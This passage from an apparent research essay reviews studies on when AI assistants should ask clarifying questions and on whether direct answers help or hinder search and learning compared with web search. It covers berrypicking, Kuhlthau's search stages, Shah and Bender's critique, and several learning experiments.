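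Asking is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If every value in the table were ten times larger, asking would be worthwhile as long as its drawbacks came to no more than 20, even with the combined reply available. A question has no value if the assistant would give the same reply whatever the user said. It also loses value if users can't answer it. If half the callers didn't know their insurer and had to get both numbers anyway, the expected value after asking would be 9, so asking would add only 1.

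Dong and colleagues tested the rule on tasks with different stakes, including guessing an animal, where success was worth 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. They also tested flight recommendations and online shopping. Their assistant matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task. But it sometimes asked too many questions when the penalty for each one was high. At the highest penalty in one set of tests, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0.

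The rule depends on estimates that are hard to get right. The language models in these tests had to estimate how likely each reading was, and their estimates were less reliable for diseases than for animals. The researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question and kept it the same for every question, though a real user may mind the fourth question more than the first.

Asking first is less valuable when the user can correct a wrong reply. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a similar rule. In the nurse example, suppose a caller who gets the wrong number loses 2 in wasted effort but then obtains the right one. Giving A's number immediately is now worth 9.4 (10 minus 30% of 2), so asking first is better only if the question itself lowers the value by less than 0.6. This assumes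 that the caller discovers the mistake, which is likely with a phone number but less so with a mistaken explanation of a symptom.

In tests with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant asked fewer questions when users could correct it. In a household task, it satisfied more of the user's preferences than an assistant that always asked, so extra questions don't guarantee a better result. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at the trade-off between asking and answering. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when set to reason at length, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether to ask. Training can change how readily a model asks, but tests with simulated users can't show how real people would respond to the questions.

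### What people thought of an assistant that asks

People with health questions often don't know which of their symptoms matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which AI models assessed medical cases accurately from full descriptions. When laypeople acted out the same cases with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to about the level of people without AI. Much of the drop came from people's difficulty supplying the necessary details.

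Sayres and colleagues at Google built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks users for details about their needs. Google Research's *Towards better health conversations* compares this approach to that of a doctor, who asks questions before explaining. The team ran four studies with a total of 163 people, who all brought their own health questions.

In the first study, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. The second study tested an assistant that included questions in its long answers. Six people preferred it to an ordinary assistant and three preferred the ordinary one, but only 1 of 10 directly answered its questions. One person took the questions as rhetorical, and some hadn't noticed them, evidently because they are easy to miss in the middle of a long answer.

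The researchers then tried putting the conversation and its questions in one column and the best answer so far in another. In the third study, twelve people compared this layout with a single column and were divided over which they preferred. The final study used the two-column design. In that study, 130 US adults used both the Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, spending at least three minutes with each.

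People rated the Wayfinding AI higher than the other assistant for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, tailoring to their situation, and understanding of their goals. They were also more satisfied with its efficiency when they rated each assistant separately, but not when they compared the two directly. They had no clear preference about which to use for a future topic, which is surprising if the questions helped as much as the other ratings suggest.

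The questions mattered more for some topics than others. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, conversations averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary assistant. On other health topics, conversations with the Wayfinding AI were not longer than those with the ordinary assistant. This fits Taylor's account, since the cause of a symptom often depends on details that people don't think to mention.

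The final study can't show how much the questions contributed, because the two assistants differed in layout as well as behavior. The Wayfinding AI also gave an answer immediately, in the second column, so people could answer its questions without waiting for help. The ratings are therefore evidence for asking questions while giving an answer. Only the small first study tested whether people would accept a delay.

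None of the four studies measured whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs about their health. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, a related project, did assess the diagnoses of agents that interview people about their symptoms. Conversations that ended in a diagnosis of infectious disease coincided with changes in people's Fitbit data that may indicate an immune response. This suggests an AI interview can detect real illness, but it doesn't show what asking questions added compared with answering directly.

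### How questions change the way people read the reply

Clarifying questions can also affect how carefully people examine the reply that follows. In an online experiment, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half got a reply immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then got a reply based on their answers.

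Each person made three decisions, each with a list of firm requirements. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance, and in two of the three decisions the reply broke one requirement. In one, for example, a smart lock had to be in place within a week. If a person said they preferred to install it themselves, the reply recommended a lock they could install but that took two weeks to arrive. Anyone could find the error by comparing the reply with the list, which stayed on the screen.

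| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted erroneous replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error when the reply had one | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also felt less need to double-check its replies, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They accepted more correct replies and more incorrect ones, by similar amounts, so answering questions did not make them better at telling the two apart.

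The increase was concentrated in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of replies with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% of replies with an error elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with that part, or they may have accepted the reply because it visibly followed their stated preference there. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

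Some of the difference in acceptance comes from preference rather than missed errors. People who got no questions received options chosen at random, so they had more reason to reject a reply that didn't suit them. They asked for changes based on preference in 19% of cases, compared with 11% among people who had answered questions. They also named the error more often, 38% against 30%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that questions made people review replies faster and accept more of them is therefore much stronger than the evidence that questions made people worse at finding errors.

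The experiment also had an artificially high rate of errors, and participants didn't have to live in the apartments they chose. Zheng and colleagues tested only questions about preferences. A question about a firm requirement, such as the date by which the lock has to work, might draw attention to that requirement instead. The experiment left out factual errors because only one of 21 people in a pilot found one, compared with six who found a broken requirement.

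These results show a limit of the nurse example, which counted every reply after a question as right. In practice, asking a question may reduce errors but also make people more likely to accept those that remain. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, an assistant that asked questions would have to make at least a quarter fewer errors to keep people from accepting more wrong replies overall. Asking which insurer a caller has could easily reduce errors that much, but asking about a minor preference probably wouldn't, even if people enjoy being asked.

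## What a single answer removes from a search

A person's needs often change as they read. An assistant can learn what someone needs now by asking good questions, but if it gives them a complete answer at the start, they may never reach the question that further reading would have led them to ask.

### How the question changes

For decades, information scientists pictured a search as a single match, in which a person turned a need into a query and got back one set of documents. Even when people could mark useful results to improve the next set, researchers assumed that the need stayed the same. Their experiments would not have worked if someone had read a few documents and then wanted something different.

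Bates (1989), in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, argued that in many real searches the question shifts as people read and get new ideas. They may start with one part of a broad topic, or with a single useful reference, and they collect useful material at every stage instead of getting it all in one final set. Bates called this "berrypicking", because people have to pick berries one at a time.

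Suppose a student wants to know why a river floods. An article on rainfall mentions that the town built houses on a marsh, so the student looks for old planning records and ends up asking who approved the houses. A direct answer to the first question might list the marsh among the causes. The student could then ask about it, and their questions could keep changing as the conversation went on. But they would first have to notice that the marsh was the interesting part, which is harder when every cause gets one line.

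People also pick berries in ways that don't involve a query. Bates described six common techniques:

- following footnotes back to earlier works
- looking up who has cited a work since
- reading straight through the volumes of a central journal
- browsing the shelves near a useful book
- searching subject indexes
- checking what else an author has written

In a survey that Bates cites, social science faculty relied far more on footnotes than on abstracting journals to find references. Over 87% said they got references from abstracting journals only occasionally, rarely or never. Librarians, however, tended to think subject indexes, of which abstracting journals are a standard kind, were the best way to find references.

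An assistant can now carry out most of these techniques, probably more thoroughly than a tired student would. The student then gets the references but misses whatever they might have noticed while searching. How much this matters depends on how often people's questions change as they search. Bates's evidence came mostly from academic research, and she could only suggest that other searches were similar.

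### Uncertainty in the middle of a search

In *Inside the Search Process*, Kuhlthau (1991) studied how people feel during a search as well as what they do. She divided the process into six stages.

| Stage | What the person does | How they commonly feel |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Recognizes that they need information | Uncertain |
| Selection | Chooses a general topic | Optimistic |
| Exploration | Reads about the topic in general | Confused, frustrated, doubtful |
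| Formulation | Settles on a focus | Clearer |
| Collection | Gathers material on that focus | Confident |
| Presentation | Finishes and uses what they found | Relieved, and satisfied or disappointed |

A focus is a personal perspective on the topic that guides the rest of the search, much as a hypothesis would. Exploration is the hardest stage because sources conflict with each other and with what the person already believed. More information can therefore make people less certain, and some give up. Rutgers' *Information Search Process*, a later account of Kuhlthau's model from her university, treats this dip in confidence as a natural part of working out what one thinks. It suggests that people should expect the dip so they don't think something has gone wrong.

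The research began with 26 academically capable high school students, who kept journals while they wrote research papers. The largest study surveyed 385 users of academic, public and school libraries at the beginning, middle and end of their searches. Their confidence rose and their thoughts became clearer, as the model predicts, but only half could state a focus by the end. Kuhlthau suggested that some tasks didn't require a focus, and that some people might find one later, while writing.

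Her evidence that the process affects the result is weaker. High school students whose confidence rose more tended to get better grades, but the correlation was only 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in grades. Most participants in the five studies were students with an assigned paper. In later workplace studies, according to Rutgers, people with routine tasks or simple questions did not usually go through the stages.

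The order of the stages is also doubtful. Sebastian (2025), in *Reframing Information-Seeking in the Age of Generative AI*, criticizes the model as too linear and argues that even Bates's account assumes people are working toward a goal. Kuhlthau had acknowledged part of this, since her more experienced participants described going back and forth between stages. Surveys at three points also couldn't have confirmed a sequence of six stages. But the claim that people often become less certain before becoming more certain doesn't depend on the exact sequence.

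### Help that comes too early

Kuhlthau wanted librarians and system designers to help people when they were most uncertain. She adapted an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought teaching works best on tasks that a learner can manage with help but not alone. Kuhlthau called the equivalent in a search the zone of intervention. Rutgers describes help outside this zone as inefficient, because people find it intrusive or overwhelming.

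A system that finds the closest match to a request therefore works well once people have settled on a focus and can say what they want. While they are still exploring, they can't yet say that, and may need help to see why two sources disagree.

Rutgers warns that search systems can make early confusion worse by overwhelming people with "everything" at once. A short answer that explains the main positions might therefore help people who are exploring more than a page of links would, but there is a risk that it also chooses a position for them.

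Librarians call one form of this mistake a "false focus", a term from a 1999 article by Kennedy, Cole and Carter. Eckel warned about it in *Fostering Self-Regulated Learning at the Reference Desk*. For example, a student might ask for something on teenagers and social media without knowing what they want to say about it. The librarian suggests the effect on sleep, because there are plenty of articles on it, and the student leaves with ten of them. But the student may still have no idea what they think, and may have stopped looking for a question they cared about.

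An assistant can go further and supply a thesis, an outline and the evidence in one reply. It could also suggest four angles and ask which one interests the student, leaving the choice of focus to them. Eckel described the false focus as a risk and didn't measure how often it happens. A borrowed focus may also be better than none for students who would otherwise have ended up without one, like half of the people in Kuhlthau's largest study.

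Studying Research's *On "The Timing of the Research Question"* (2021) discusses Nutefall and Ryder's interviews with librarians and other faculty, who agreed on what makes a research question good but disagreed about when students should settle on one. The librarians thought students should do so before they search. The other faculty thought students should begin with a vague idea and let the search produce the question, which is closer to what Bates and Kuhlthau observed. If the other faculty are right, an assistant that begins with "What exactly is your research question?" could push a student into a false focus.

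### Four dimensions of a search strategy

What people need from a system also depends on how they are searching. Nicholas Belkin, who had earlier argued that people can't specify what they don't know, worked with other colleagues to classify search strategies along four dimensions. Shah and Bender used their classification to examine Google's plans for answering questions with language models.

| Dimension | One option | The other option |
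|---|---|---|
| Method | Searching for a known item | Scanning through a set of items |
| Goal | Selecting an item | Learning what is there |
| Mode of retrieval | Specifying what one wants | Recognizing it on sight |
| Resource | The items themselves | Information about the items, such as who produced them |

Two options for each of four dimensions give 16 possible strategies, and people switch between them during a search. Looking up a known web page combines the options in the left column: searching, selecting, specifying and using the item itself. Shah and Bender accepted that a direct answer seems well suited to this strategy, but they still worried about questions on dangerous subjects, such as when a person on the painkiller OxyContin asks how many drinks they can have that night.

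Shah and Bender gave the example of a person at risk of losing their home who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. The person doesn't yet know what kinds of help exist, so they need to look over the options and learn who is behind each one. Shah and Bender argued that a system that combined some of these pages into one text would prevent the person from building their own picture of what was available. Someone who hears only about a charity, for example, might never find out that the city also offers help.

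A person with a court hearing tomorrow may have no time to survey the options, so one good referral could help them more than a page of links. A page of links can also put a predatory company next to a legal aid office, with little to distinguish them. An assistant could instead group the organizations by type, say what each offers, and explain how to recognize a predatory one. That answer is also synthesized, but it keeps the range of options and the information about them. The example is therefore a stronger argument against leaving out options than against synthesis.

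A buyer who asks "What is the best mattress?" may not know what a mattress should cost or which qualities to compare. Shah and Bender pointed out that the buyer could go to a store or a website, look through the choices and pick a few to assess. This is a search by scanning and recognition. Once the buyer knows what matters to them, they can start to specify it, as someone does when filtering TV stands by price, size and rating.

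Clarifying questions are less useful here than for the advice-nurse request, because the caller already knew who their insurer was, while the mattress buyer hasn't formed a preference yet. If an assistant asks how firm the mattress should be, the buyer may guess, and the recommendation will then depend on that guess. The assistant might do better to describe three very different mattresses and let the buyer react to them, though the buyer still can't try them by lying down.

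### Three complaints about the answer

Shah and Bender drew three general complaints from their examples. The first was that an answer sounds more final than a set of places to look. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. The question presupposes that one language is the ugliest, and anyone who answers it accepts that premise. Shah and Bender wanted the system to challenge the premise instead.

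They also complained that synthesis hides the range of sources. In their view, people who are told that several viewpoints exist also need to know how widely supported each one is and what kinds of documents support it. Otherwise a fringe idea can look like one side of an even debate.

The remaining complaint was that a single false answer comes with nothing to compare it with. Someone who reads a false claim in a list of search results may find it contradicted on the next page, but someone who sees only the false answer may plan further searches around the mistake.

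With more accurate models, people will run into fewer dead ends. But accuracy doesn't restore a range of sources, and answers may seem even more final when they come from an assistant that is nearly always right. The assistant can help with that by saying how sure it is or questioning the premise. The range of sources depends mainly on what the assistant includes.

### The proposal for an expert that answers

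Shah and Bender were responding in part to *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from researchers at Google. It starts from the idea that people who need information want to talk to an expert, but often have to use a search engine, which gives them references instead of an answer. Language models could write an answer, but Metzler and colleagues called the models of the time "dilettantes". The models made things up and couldn't cite documents to support what they wrote. The researchers proposed combining them with search technology to produce something closer to an expert's advice.

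The two sides agreed on more than the criticism suggests. Shah and Bender themselves say the proposal called for answers that were transparent, cited their sources and handled diverse perspectives fairly. It also suggested giving a range of answers to controversial questions. The two sides disagreed mainly over who should make sense of the sources. Shah and Bender wanted tools that would help people do it, and objected to tools that "purport to do it all for them".

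They also objected that Metzler and colleagues had offered no evidence that anyone wanted such an expert, and called it "a technologist's dream". That objection is weaker now that so many people use AI assistants, but wide use doesn't show that an answer serves people best when they are still exploring.

Shah and Bender separated their technical objections from their conceptual ones, and considered the conceptual ones more important. On the technical side, they argued that language models only learn which words tend to go together, so a model might answer an arithmetic problem correctly, but only because it happened to put together the right text without reasoning. They also thought that nothing in the proposed design would reliably connect the generated text to the source it cited.

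Most of this no longer applies to later systems. Models now reason through long problems in mathematics and programming, and many assistants search the web and link their statements to the pages they found. Those links can still be wrong, but a reader can open them and check. Assistants can also sort housing services by type, or compare mattresses, in ways that Shah and Bender did not expect from a language model.

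Their argument about interaction doesn't depend on these technical claims. Even an assistant that never made a mistake would do the scanning and comparing for users, who would then have less chance to find out what they wanted or what else was available. Shah and Bender noted that someone looking at a list of results can at least ask where they come from and what is missing. A single answer gives them less to start from. Sebastian makes the related point that generated answers blur the line between retrieving information and synthesizing it. A reader may not be able to tell which parts of a paragraph came from a source and which the system added to join them.

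But people often accept a single answer from human experts. A tenant with a good lawyer doesn't usually want to survey housing law. The argument for interaction is therefore strongest when the right result depends on the user's own preferences or perspective, as when choosing a mattress or writing an essay. It is weaker when the user needs a correct answer to a settled question and doesn't want to learn about the subject.

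### Whether AI answers narrow the sources

People would not necessarily see a wider range of sources without the AI, although the complaint about hidden range assumes they would. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of the links in Google's AI Overviews were among the top ten ordinary results, and more than 40% were outside the top 100, where few people would have scrolled. Five AI systems also tended to cite less popular sites. Between 81% and 86% of their sites were among the million most popular, compared with 89% of the sites in ordinary results.

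These figures show that AI search reaches pages that ordinary search ranks low, which may help someone with an unusual problem. But unfamiliar sources aren't necessarily more varied or better. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) likewise found that AI search was less likely to retrieve popular websites, but also less likely to retrieve educational and government sites. It retrieved more content from Google-owned websites. Losing government pages could be a serious drawback for the person facing eviction.

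In the same comparison, AI search gave less consistent results when researchers repeated a query. Two tenants who ask the same question might therefore hear about different organizations without knowing it. Across many users, this variety could spread attention among more organizations, but it doesn't help either tenant see the whole range.

*The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), however, cites an audit by Aral, Li and Zuo, which found that AI answers draw on fewer, more central sources. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. An answer that cites only four pages, all from outside the top 100 search results, gives fewer sources than a results page but comes from a broader search.

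None of these comparisons measures how much of the range a reader takes in. A system may consult 30 pages but mention only two views. People who get an answer also tend to open fewer of the pages behind it, as in the laboratory study by Wu and colleagues. A list of ten links doesn't guarantee much variety either if the reader opens only the first.

### What people do before and after they use an assistant

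Iannelli and Ai studied how assistants fit into people's searches by linking each participant's records of assistant use, web searches and page visits. The participants belonged to a research panel in the United States and Great Britain and had agreed to have their activity recorded. The main analysis covers February 2026. It includes the use of standalone assistants, nearly all of it ChatGPT and Gemini, but not the AI answers within Google's search results.

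The researchers divided each person's activity into sessions, which ended after 30 minutes without recorded activity. They checked whether people visited other web pages before, during or after using the assistant. For comparison, they did the same for sessions in which the same people used a search engine but no assistant, counting visits to pages outside the search engine.

| Other web activity in the session | Sessions with an assistant | Search-centered sessions |
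|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterward | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| On both sides or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

These figures are averages across people, so heavy users don't dominate them. Among people who had both kinds of session, the share of sessions with no outside web step was 13.0 percentage points higher for the assistant, and 13.6 points higher in March.

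The records can't show whether the assistant met the person's need in the third of sessions with no outside web step. Someone who got a perfect answer and someone who gave up in confusion would both produce such a session. So would someone who checked the answer in a book or in a mobile app, which the panel didn't record. Iannelli and Ai also had no access to the text of the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a person was looking for information or making a request that rarely calls for a web search, such as shortening an email.

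That also makes it hard to say whether assistants cause people to visit fewer pages. Comparing the same person's sessions rules out the explanation that assistant users browse less in general, but people may still take different tasks to the assistant. If they use ChatGPT to rewrite emails and Google to find shops, the sessions will differ even if the assistant has no effect on how anyone searches. The researchers checked some of their results within broad categories such as shopping and news, but they assigned the categories from the pages people visited. A session with no page visits has no category, so the check can't explain why those sessions are more common with an assistant.

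The share also varies widely. It was 20.7% in Great Britain and 50.9% in the United States, and 27.3% for ChatGPT and 48.8% for Gemini. It also depends on how sessions are divided. With every session counted equally, the share fell from 46.9% with a 15-minute limit to 29.2% with a 60-minute limit. In each country and for each of the two main assistants, it was still higher than for search-centered sessions. Iannelli and Ai work for the company Scrunch AI and did not publish the size of the panel because they consider it commercially sensitive.

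The order of events also differed. In search-centered sessions, people visited content pages more often after their last search (60.2% of sessions) than before their first (46.7%). In sessions with assistants, they visited content pages more often before the conversation (45.5%) than afterward (38.9%). If the reading and the conversation belonged to the same task, some people may be exploring by themselves first and then asking the assistant to help them make sense of what they found. By Kuhlthau's account, that would be a better time for a synthesized answer than the beginning. But the two can also be unrelated, as when someone reads the news and then asks for a recipe.

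## What people learn from answers and from searches

Records of page visits show what people do around a conversation with an assistant, but not what they know afterward. To measure that, researchers have had people study a subject with an assistant or a search engine and then take a test or write about it. The results conflict, partly because "knowing" something can mean different things.

### Knowing a fact and understanding why

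Suppose someone salts a sliced cucumber, sees water collect in the bowl, and asks an assistant why. It replies that the cause is osmosis. If the assistant is reliable, the person now knows the cause but may not know what osmosis is.

Philosophers call this learning from testimony, or believing something on someone else's word. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that educated people hold many of their beliefs this way and can be rational to do so. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had all the expertise the work needed, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concluded that people who insist on thinking everything through themselves will sometimes hold worse-founded beliefs than people who defer to an expert. By his reasoning, the cook can take "osmosis" on trust, as long as they have good reason to think the source is reliable.

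People can be told the cause of an event without understanding why it happened. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a parent tells a young child so. The child knows the cause but doesn't understand why the house burned down, because they have no idea how wiring could start a fire. The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something happens can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and work out what would happen in a similar case.

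That last ability is easy to test with the cucumber example. In osmosis, water moves through a membrane toward the side with more dissolved material. Salt dissolves on the cucumber's wet surface, so water leaves the cells. To predict that a raisin in fresh water will swell, because its sugar is on the inside, a person has to understand this and not just know the word "osmosis".

This doesn't show that people gain understanding from searching but not from answers. A web page is also someone else's word, and a person could read ten pages and remember only "osmosis". An assistant could explain the whole process and then ask about the raisin. The case for searching depends on the further claim that people come to understand a subject by comparing and connecting sources, and that they skip this work when an assistant has done it for them.

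### What people felt they learned and what they wrote

Melumad and Yun tested this claim in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (2025, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*). Some participants learned about a subject from AI summaries and others from ordinary search links. The subjects included how to plant a vegetable garden and how to cope with financial scams (Price, 2025, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*). In most of the experiments, participants used their tool as they liked and then wrote advice for a friend (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*).

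*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people learned about vegetable gardens from Google or ChatGPT. Across the experiments, people who used AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person.

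The education writer Stephen Downes objected that the two tools may have led people to different sources. In the second experiment, however, 1,979 participants each typed one query and received the same results, which the researchers had prepared either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Participants who got the summary still developed shallower knowledge by the researchers' measures. The third experiment compared Google's links with Google's AI Overview, so a difference between the two companies' products can't explain its result.

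In another experiment, people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any link, and that the disadvantage remained. We would expect this result if most people read only the summary. The experiment doesn't show how much people would have learned if they had opened the links.

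Part of Melumad and Yun's evidence of "depth" is self-reported. In a passage that Downes quotes, they list "greater felt learning" and a greater sense of owning the knowledge among the signs of deeper knowledge. The Wartburg librarians found that such feelings are a poor guide to learning. Self-reports can also make an assistant seem more helpful than it was. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower on a test than students who had studied in traditional ways.

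The advice is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the writers thought of their own learning. A separate group of 1,501 people rated some of it and were less likely to adopt advice from writers who had learned from AI summaries. But advice depends on how much someone is willing to write. Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so a person who had learned a lot about tomatoes could still write only three lines. People who have read similar summaries will also tend to write similar advice, however well they understood the material.

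The experiments were also large enough to detect small differences, so they support the claim that summaries lead to thinner advice more strongly than the claim that people lose a great deal by using them.

### How people scored on tests

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) expected chatbot users to learn less about debated topics than search engine users. They assigned 194 people a statement such as "Bottled water should be banned" and had them list arguments for and against it. People then researched the topic with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Afterward they listed arguments again and explained their own position.

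| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterward | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| How much people felt they had learned (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time spent with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

Neither of the first two differences was statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the true difference in new arguments is probably between 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more with the chatbot, so a large loss is unlikely. But most people have already heard the arguments about school uniforms or vegetarian diets, so they have less to learn from either tool. GPT-5 mini also did most of the scoring, although its scores closely matched a researcher's on the 20 responses they both scored.

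*Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) examined how students learn less familiar material. The researchers first surveyed 75 educators, and only 9 considered a chatbot the best source for a student studying alone. Then 92 university students studied the solar system, statistical sampling and database systems on three different days. Each student used textbooks for one subject, Google for another and ChatGPT for the third. After 40 minutes of study, they drew a map of the concepts they had learned and answered nine multiple-choice questions.

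The students' concept maps included an average of 23.8 concepts after they used ChatGPT and 18.7 after they used textbooks. They also drew more connections between concepts after using ChatGPT, and these matched other students' connections about as well as the ones they drew after using textbooks. On the questions, students did worse with textbooks than with Google or ChatGPT, and the researchers reported no significant difference between Google and ChatGPT. The textbooks were at a disadvantage because students had little time and couldn't search them by keyword.

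Two weeks later, students answered the same questions in a different order. The textbooks' disadvantage had shrunk, and within each subject the three sources did not clearly differ. Students apparently forgot less of what they had read in textbooks but didn't end up knowing more.

An assistant can also work alongside a search engine. In *Search+Chat*, Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025) gave 20 undergraduates a web search tool and another 20 the same tool with a chat panel that ran on GPT-3.5. Both groups had 40 minutes to learn about osmosis and diffusion. The test, which biology faculty had helped develop, paired each question about what happens with one about why, so a student who had only memorized the word "osmosis" would do poorly.

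The researchers measured how much each student learned out of what they had left to learn:

*normalized gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)*

A student who goes from 50% to 75%, for example, has a gain of 0.5. The median gain was 0.47 with the chat panel and 0.26 without it. A week later it was 0.38 and 0.17, so the gap between the medians hadn't narrowed. If you picked one student from each group at random, the one with the chat panel would have the larger gain about 67% of the time immediately afterward and 62% of the time a week later. If the groups didn't differ, it would be 50%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only 40 students.

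*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students in half the computer labs could use AI tools, and the rest could not. Both groups could use websites and an introductory reading. All the students then took a test without any help.

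Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.3 percentage points above the baseline of 56.3%, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate. A week later the difference was 0.27 standard deviations. Only 69% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If only they benefited, their gain was about 0.36 standard deviations. They mostly asked AI to explain difficult concepts, and only 16% used it to draft text. However, students in the AI group also broke the test rules more often, so cheating may account for some of the gain.

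*The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that link the use of language models in education to moderate to large improvements in achievement. The analyses cover many kinds of teaching, so they are only indirect evidence about replacing a search with an answer. One of them also found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy than on their knowledge and skills.

### Applying knowledge to a real case

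Most of these tests used clear, self-contained questions, but people often learn about a subject to deal with something messier, such as the label on a box of cereal. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, using either ChatGPT or Google without its AI summaries. Participants also kept a diary. For the final test, they answered factual and applied questions and wrote a meal plan.

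The Google group averaged 12.86 points and the ChatGPT group 11.62, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The reported p-value of 0.069 appears to count only differences in Google's favor. If people learned equally well with both tools, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study, and those who finished may have differed in ways that affected their scores.

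Two multiple-choice questions accounted for much of the difference:

| Answered correctly | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a nutrition label, before the study | 64% | 62% |
| Interpreting the same label, after the study | 57% | 95% |
| Comparing animal and plant protein, after the study | 21% | 57% |

The researchers tested each of the nine multiple-choice questions separately, so a difference on one of them could easily be due to chance. The label result is more convincing than the protein result because the groups started out equal and the diaries suggest an explanation. People in the ChatGPT group complained that they hadn't seen real labels, and some went to look at packages in their own kitchens. The diaries may also explain the protein result, since one person wrote that ChatGPT assumed everyone eats meat.

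The groups also took different things from their sessions. One person asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient (protein, fat and carbohydrate) a balanced meal should have, and got a meal plan followed by an offer of a grocery list. Someone who searched Google for much the same thing found a dietitian's blog, which said carbohydrates should supply 45% to 65% of calories. In the ChatGPT group, 47% of diary entries mentioned taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan, compared with 6% in the Google group. General principles appeared in 66% of the ChatGPT group's entries and 97% of the Google group's.

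Someone who just wants to cook dinner may be better off with the meal plan. The person who received it intended to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans because making them had always been "overwhelming". But this person had signed up to learn about nutrition, and a finished plan doesn't teach someone how to adapt it when a store is out of lentils.

People in the ChatGPT group also explored less. About a third of their entries described starting with a narrow question, often about their own weight or diet, compared with 4% of entries in the Google group. Casual browsing appeared in 9% of the ChatGPT group's entries and 44% of the Google group's. This loss fits Bates's account of searching, since people who don't browse have fewer chances to find a question they hadn't thought of.

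### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in much more than whether people used AI.

| Experiment | Could AI users also search the web? | AI model or product | Longest delay before testing | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Usually not | ChatGPT or AI Overviews | None | Thinner advice |
| Mittal and colleagues | Not for the main task | ChatGPT | About a week after the first lesson | Lower scores, not significant |
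| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | No | GPT-5 mini | None | No clear difference |
| Yang, Shin and colleagues | No | GPT-4o | Two weeks | Similar to Google |
| Yang, Urgo and colleagues | Yes | GPT-3.5 | One week | Higher gains, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | Mainly GPT-4o | One week | Higher scores |

People did best when they had an assistant as well as the web, which may be closer to how many people use assistants. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who took up language models visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined the two tools. But in the *Search+Chat* experiment, people with the chat panel read less. They opened about half as many search results and spent 13 minutes on web pages instead of 21, yet they learned at least as much. They may have used the chat to clear up confusion that another web page wouldn't have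 resolved.

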